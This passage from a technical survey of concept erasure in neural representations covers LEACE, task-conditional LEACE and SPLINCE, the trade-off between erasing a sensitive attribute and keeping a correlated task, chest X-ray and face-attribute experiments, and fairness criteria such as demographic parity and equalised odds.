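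Errors in the estimate cause leakage. Suppose the eraser in the two-vector example uses an estimate of 0.70 for the probability of group B's common vector, when the true value is 0.75. To make the outputs equally likely, it sends this vector to $a$ five sevenths of the time. Output $a$ then has a true probability of 0.536 in group B and 0.5 in group A, so an adversary can guess the group with 51.8% accuracy. Many more such errors are possible in a representation with thousands of dimensions.

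### The intractability conjecture

*LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear adversary from recovering a concept without damaging other information in the representation, unless the data-generating process is known in detail. One motivation was the finding by Ravfogel and colleagues that erasure with one kernel does not protect against classifiers that use another.

The argument is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can decrypt it without the key.

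For example, suppose each representation consists of a random 128-bit string $S$ and one further bit,

$$B = Z \oplus F_k(S).$$

Here $F_k$ is a function with a secret key $k$, whose values look random to anyone without the key, and $\oplus$ flips $Z$ whenever $F_k(S) = 1$. Someone with the key can always recover $Z$, but no efficient classifier without it can do noticeably better than guessing on new examples, even after training on many labelled ones. An eraser that learns from data would find almost no dependence to remove.

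Yet erasing the concept here is easy for someone who knows how the data were generated. Deleting $B$ leaves $S$, which is independent of $Z$ and keeps 128 of the 129 bits, which is exactly the bound. This requires no decryption, so erasing a concept is not always as hard as extracting it. The difficulty is knowing what to delete, so this example fits the exception for known data-generating processes. *LEACE* suggests that in such cases an eraser could break the causal links between the concept and the representation. The conjecture remains unproved.

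The example also shows that the conjecture depends on the attacker. An attacker without the key cannot recover $Z$ from the original vectors, so erasure is unnecessary against that attacker. The hidden bit matters only if the attacker has information or computing power that the eraser lacked.

### What recent successes show

Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder brought most tested classifiers close to chance, a year after *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* called the problem largely open. These results do not refute the conjecture, because it concerns the worst case. One kind of representation on which every efficient erasure method fails would be enough to make it true, even if erasure is easy for biographies and tweets.

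They do suggest that the worst case is unusual in practice. Ordinary classifiers could read gender and race from the original vectors, which means that much of that information was in a form that learning algorithms can find and remove. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence on the concept is smooth. Without such a restriction, a complicated enough function can fit an apparent relationship in any finite sample, even between independent variables. An encrypted bit violates this assumption, and both the eraser and the probes used to test it would probably miss the bit.

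Probes can miss information even without encryption. Simai and colleagues tested an edit that matches the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B. New probes detected toxicity in the edited states with 71.3% accuracy (chance was 50%). After the researchers inverted the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited states. An attacker who knew the published formula could also invert the edit. The autoencoder's edit has no inverse, and after that edit, probes detected toxicity with 77.1% accuracy.

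Most of the successful tests used frozen vectors from networks whose training did not reward hiding the concept. *LEACE* raises the possibility of applying erasure during training, but notes that the network might then learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly. Success on frozen vectors is therefore weak evidence about networks trained with erasure.

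## When the sensitive attribute is correlated with the task

Surgeons are more often men and nurses more often women, so a person's profession is evidence of their gender. Erasing gender from a whole dataset removes some of the information that predicts profession, yet it can leave gender easy to detect among people in the same profession. A linear eraser cannot avoid both problems if the task is correlated with the attribute, as He and colleagues prove. They propose erasing the attribute within each task class instead, which keeps more of the information about the task but lets people guess the attribute from the task.

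### Too strong and too weak

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, where 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons and the rest are nurses. Let $Y=1$ for surgeons and $Z=1$ for men, and let the representation be $X = (Y, Z)$. If we delete the second coordinate to erase gender, the result is still not linearly guarded, because the first coordinate averages 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

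LEACE makes the averages equal. Its formula gives

$$r(X) = \big(Y - 0.6\,(Z - \tfrac12),\; \tfrac12\big),$$

which makes the gender coordinate constant and changes the profession coordinate as follows.

| Person | Share of dataset | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Female nurse | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |

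Men and women now both average 0.5. But male surgeons and female nurses, who make up 80% of the dataset, are only 0.4 apart instead of 1, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Anyone who knows a person's profession can now also tell their gender from this coordinate, which originally contained nothing about gender except what profession implies.

### Why both kinds of equality cannot hold

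Let $\pi_z$ be the share of group $z$ in task class 1, so $\pi_1 = 0.8$ and $\pi_0 = 0.2$ in the example. Suppose an eraser gives the two groups equal means within each task class, and call the class means $m_1$ and $m_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(X)\mid Z=z] = \pi_z m_1 + (1-\pi_z)\,m_0 = m_0 + \pi_z(m_1 - m_0).$$

Subtracting one group from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r(X)\mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[r(X)\mid Z=0] = (\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

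Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. Then either $\pi_1 = \pi_0$, so the attribute and the task are uncorrelated, or $m_1 = m_0$, so no linear predictor can learn anything about the task.

The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. Suppose $r(X)$ is independent of $Z$ both overall and within each task class. The calculation above then applies to the average of any bounded function of $r(X)$, so if the task and the attribute are correlated, $r(X)$ has the same distribution in both task classes and contains no information about the task. If Obliviator or the conditional autoencoder made $r(X)$ fully independent of $Z$ overall but kept some information about a correlated task, $r(X)$ would still contain information about $Z$ within at least one task class.

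A score that is uncorrelated with $Z$ has a squared correlation with $Y$ of at most $1 - \mathrm{corr}(Y,Z)^2$. In the example, the correlation is 0.6, so after any globally guarded edit, linear regression can explain at most 64% of the variance in profession, and LEACE reaches this limit. Classification accuracy can still be higher, and a threshold at 0.5 identifies every profession in the table correctly.

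The covariance that LEACE removes has three parts. Let $q$ be the share of examples in task class 1. For each class $y$, let $\mu_y$ be its mean representation, $\rho_y$ its share with $Z=1$, and $c_y$ the covariance of $X$ with $Z$ inside it. Then

$$\Sigma_{XZ} = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The last term comes from the correlation between the attribute and the task. LEACE removes only the direction of the sum, so if $c_0$ and $c_1$ point in different directions, some covariance within the classes remains, even when the attribute and the task are uncorrelated.

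### What the task label already reveals

Someone who knows only that a person is a surgeon can guess that the person is a man. This is called *imputation*, and no eraser can prevent it if the recipient is supposed to learn the task label (here, the profession). *Conditional leakage* is the additional information about the attribute that the representation gives someone who already knows the task label.

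Ranking people by their task label alone gives an AUROC of

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|\pi_1-\pi_0|,$$

which is 0.8 in the example. If the representation adds nothing to the task label, no attacker can exceed this *imputation ceiling*. An attack that does exceed it therefore proves conditional leakage, but a weaker attack does not rule leakage out. After LEACE, ranking people by the remaining number gives an AUROC of only 0.64 for gender, although gender is perfectly readable within each profession.

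To measure conditional leakage directly, He and colleagues compare only people in the same task class. If $n_{yz}$ is the number of test examples in class $y$ and group $z$, the *conditional AUROC* of an attacker's score $s$ is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{cond}}(s) = \sum_{y} \frac{n_{y1}\,n_{y0}}{n_{01}n_{00}+n_{11}n_{10}}\;\mathrm{AUC}(s;\, Z \mid Y=y).$$

The attacker may use the task label when computing the score. In the example, the conditional AUROC after LEACE is 1. A conditional AUROC of 0.5 does not guarantee safety, because the attacker may be weak, or above-chance results in one class may cancel below-chance results in the other.

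### Task-conditional LEACE

*Task-conditional LEACE*, or TC-LEACE, removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the part that comes from the task. He and colleagues derive it by applying ordinary LEACE to a different concept, made of two numbers:

$$T_y = \mathbf{1}[Y=y]\,(Z-\rho_y), \qquad y = 0, 1.$$

For a surgeon in the example, $T_1 = Z - 0.8$ and $T_0 = 0$. Both numbers average zero within each class, which gives

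$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, T_y) = P(Y=y)\,c_y .$$

Erasing $T$ therefore removes both within-class covariances. With $W$ as the whitening matrix, the eraser is

$$r_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi_C\,W(x-\mu),$$

where $\Pi_C$ projects onto the space spanned by $Wc_0$ and $Wc_1$. By the LEACE theorem, this is the smallest affine edit that gives the two groups equal means within every task class. It removes at most two dimensions.

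In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the profession coordinate unchanged and sets the gender coordinate to 0.8 for every surgeon and 0.2 for every nurse. These are the shares of men in the two professions, so the gender coordinate contains no information beyond the task label.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires the task and attribute labels for each example, and enough examples of every combination, but applying it requires neither label. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate LEACE eraser for each task class, so the receiver has to predict the class before choosing an eraser. The erasers are refitted every five epochs while the encoder is trained, because the encoder could otherwise learn to move the attribute into directions that a fixed eraser does not remove.

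Eid and colleagues tested their method on face images, with smiling as the task and gender as the sensitive attribute. A nonlinear attacker predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the task label alone. As with the imputation ceiling, scoring below this baseline does not rule out conditional leakage.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat it. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the imputation ceiling was 0.886.

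These are the AUROCs on new patients, computed with vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. For each attack, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network and chose between them using validation data.

| Goal | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
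| Infer a tube without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Infer a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, and conditional leakage was about the same as with LEACE. An auditor who looked only at attacks without the diagnosis would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more. They would also pass LEACE, because 0.804 is below the ceiling.

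About 73% of the linear loss under LEACE came from comparing patients with a tube to patients without one. As in the surgeon example, LEACE had pushed the most common combinations together, and the linear classifier was now worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients with tubes than in those without. TC-LEACE had a higher AUROC than LEACE even when all the images compared were free of tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so its advantage did not come only from letting the classifier use tubes as a shortcut.

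Neither eraser stopped the neural networks from recovering the sensitive attribute. A logistic regression that knew the diagnosis also recovered it slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (conditional AUROC 0.624 against 0.606), probably because only about 100 of the images used for fitting had a tube but no pneumothorax. When the researchers instead fitted the erasers to the vectors to be released, the logistic regression scored 0.483 and 0.502 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, and 0.530 and 0.564 after LEACE.

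Another eraser, which works like oracle LEACE, made the leak worse. With RAD-DINO, a neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944 after erasure. The eraser subtracted the overall difference between the groups, which gave patients with the same diagnosis an additional shift that depended on whether they had a tube.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

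He and colleagues also measured conditional leakage on the 85 CelebA pairs and four image models described earlier, because a single medical example cannot show how the effects depend on the strength of the correlation. The magnitude of the difference $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$ ranged from 0 to 0.684, and was largest with smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the attribute.

They also derived a way to predict the cost before erasing anything. Suppose a task score is normally distributed with the same spread in all four combinations of $Y$ and $Z$, and the two task classes are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart within each group. The AUROC for comparing two people from the same group is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$. If guardedness only shifts the groups relative to each other, then for positive $\beta$ the AUROCs across groups become

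$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The lower value applies to pairs that follow the correlation, such as a male surgeon and a female nurse. These pairs are more common than the reverse, so the overall AUROC usually falls. Predictions of this loss from the original vectors were off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92% to 96% of its variation across the pairs.

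LEACE did little to protect the attributes within task classes. The conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900 across the four models, and at least 91.5% of the original advantage over chance remained. A logistic regression given the task label reached 0.579 with CLIP, one of the four models, and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest correlations.

TC-LEACE helped mainly when the correlation was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers on comparisons between groups. In the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. A preplanned test across all 85 pairs found no significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons, with p-values between 0.056 and 0.109. Ordinary LEACE is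 therefore a reasonable choice when the correlation is weak.

### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep linear guardedness over the whole dataset but add a constraint that protects the task. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest affine edit that satisfies

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

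For a binary attribute and task, let $v = \Sigma_{XZ}$ and $u = \Sigma_{XY}$, and suppose the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse. The solution is then

$$P = I - \frac{v\,g^\top}{g^\top v}, \qquad g = \Sigma^{-1}(v - \lambda u), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives LEACE. Both methods move vectors along $v$, but by distances given by different scores. SPLINCE sets $\lambda$ so that $g^\top u = 0$. Its score then has no covariance with the task, so moving the vectors by that score leaves their covariance with the task unchanged. If $u$ and $v$ are parallel, no edit can satisfy both constraints.

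In the surgeon example, let $s = (Y-\tfrac12) - 0.6(Z-\tfrac12)$. After subtracting the mean, the two erasers give

$$\text{LEACE: } (s,\; 0), \qquad\quad \text{SPLINCE: } (1.56\,s,\; 0.94\,s).$$

The LEACE and SPLINCE outputs both contain only the number $s$, so they contain the same information, and within each profession, gender is equally readable from either. SPLINCE stretches the output until surgeons and nurses are again 1 apart on average in the profession coordinate, compared with 0.64 under LEACE.

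As with LEACE and mean projection, the choice of method makes no difference to a linear classifier refitted without regularisation. SPLINCE can help only a frozen classifier or one refitted with regularisation, which penalises the large weights needed to use a small signal. In the chest X-ray tests, the two methods' results for refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009.

Holstege and colleagues tested regularised refitting on biographies, where the task was to predict whether someone was a professor and the sensitive attribute was gender. They also erased language from vectors of online comments in English, German and French while trying to preserve toxicity. They varied the correlation between task and attribute in the training data and tested on data without it. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst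 combination of task and attribute.

In one experiment, Llama models with a frozen output layer completed prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to erase the stereotype and keep the factual gender information. Each entry below is the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when one score rises by one and the other stays fixed.

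| Eraser | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept much more of the factual signal, although Llama 3 still lost some of it. All the stereotype factors fell below 1, so among professions with the same factual score, a male stereotype now made "he" slightly less likely. The conflict theorem would explain this. If the two scores are positively correlated, a model that still uses the fact must overcorrect for the stereotype to have zero overall covariance with it.

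SPLINCE can require a large edit to protect the task covariance, and it sometimes failed in the middle layers of a language model. Holstege and colleagues have no theory that predicts when it will beat LEACE.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead transform the vectors before erasure. They measure how much of the task's predictability disappears when LEACE removes the attribute, then train the transformation to reduce this drop. When existing erasers were applied after the transformation, worst-group accuracy was 21.9 points higher on average, with similar leakage. Such a transformation can separate features that the network has mixed, but it cannot remove the correlation in the data. In the surgeon example, profession and gender already have separate coordinates, yet LEACE still removes 36% of the explained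 variance in profession.

### Which fairness criterion each constraint serves

*Demographic parity* requires a classifier to give a positive prediction to the same share of each group. *Equalised odds* requires this only among people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=1,\,Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1\mid Z=0,\,Y=y) \quad\text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

*Equal opportunity* applies the same condition only to $y=1$. Global erasure with LEACE or SPLINCE is meant to achieve demographic parity, while TC-LEACE is meant to achieve equalised odds. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) had earlier made the same distinction in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, for a method that equalises group means while reducing the number of dimensions. For equal opportunity, they fit the method only to examples with a positive label.

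Equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. In the surgeon example, a threshold of 0.5 after LEACE still labels 80% of men and 20% of women as surgeons. Kleindessner and colleagues show that equal means are enough for demographic parity if both groups' vectors are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, because the vectors are then independent of the attribute.

The true-positive-rate gap in the biographies test measures equal opportunity within each profession, a criterion global erasers were not designed to meet. This helps explain why much of LEACE's improvement disappeared when researchers refitted the profession classifier.

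Demographic parity limits accuracy, and Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculate by how much in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier gives a positive prediction to a share $a$ of both groups, it must be wrong about at least a share $|\pi_z - a|$ of group $z$. The two error rates therefore add up to at least $|\pi_1 - \pi_0|$. In the surgeon example, the sum is at least 60%, so the classifier is wrong about at least 30% of one group. Equalised odds does not impose this limit, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about *accuracy parity*, which requires the same error rate in both groups.

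The case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels reflect discrimination. If an employer has rejected qualified women for years, "was hired" is a poor measure of who deserved the job, and treating men and women equally within each label class would preserve that discrimination. Global erasure also needs no task labels, so it suits vectors that people will use for many purposes.

The case for equalised odds is strongest when the label is a reliable fact, such as a diagnosis. He et al. warn that erasing sex or race globally from medical vectors would also suppress real differences in how common a disease is. However, equalised odds cannot make every kind of error equal. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof by Chouldechova that if the true rates differ between groups, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier that satisfies equalised odds cannot also make its predictions equally reliable for both.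 The chance that a person with a positive result has the disease would then differ between men and women.
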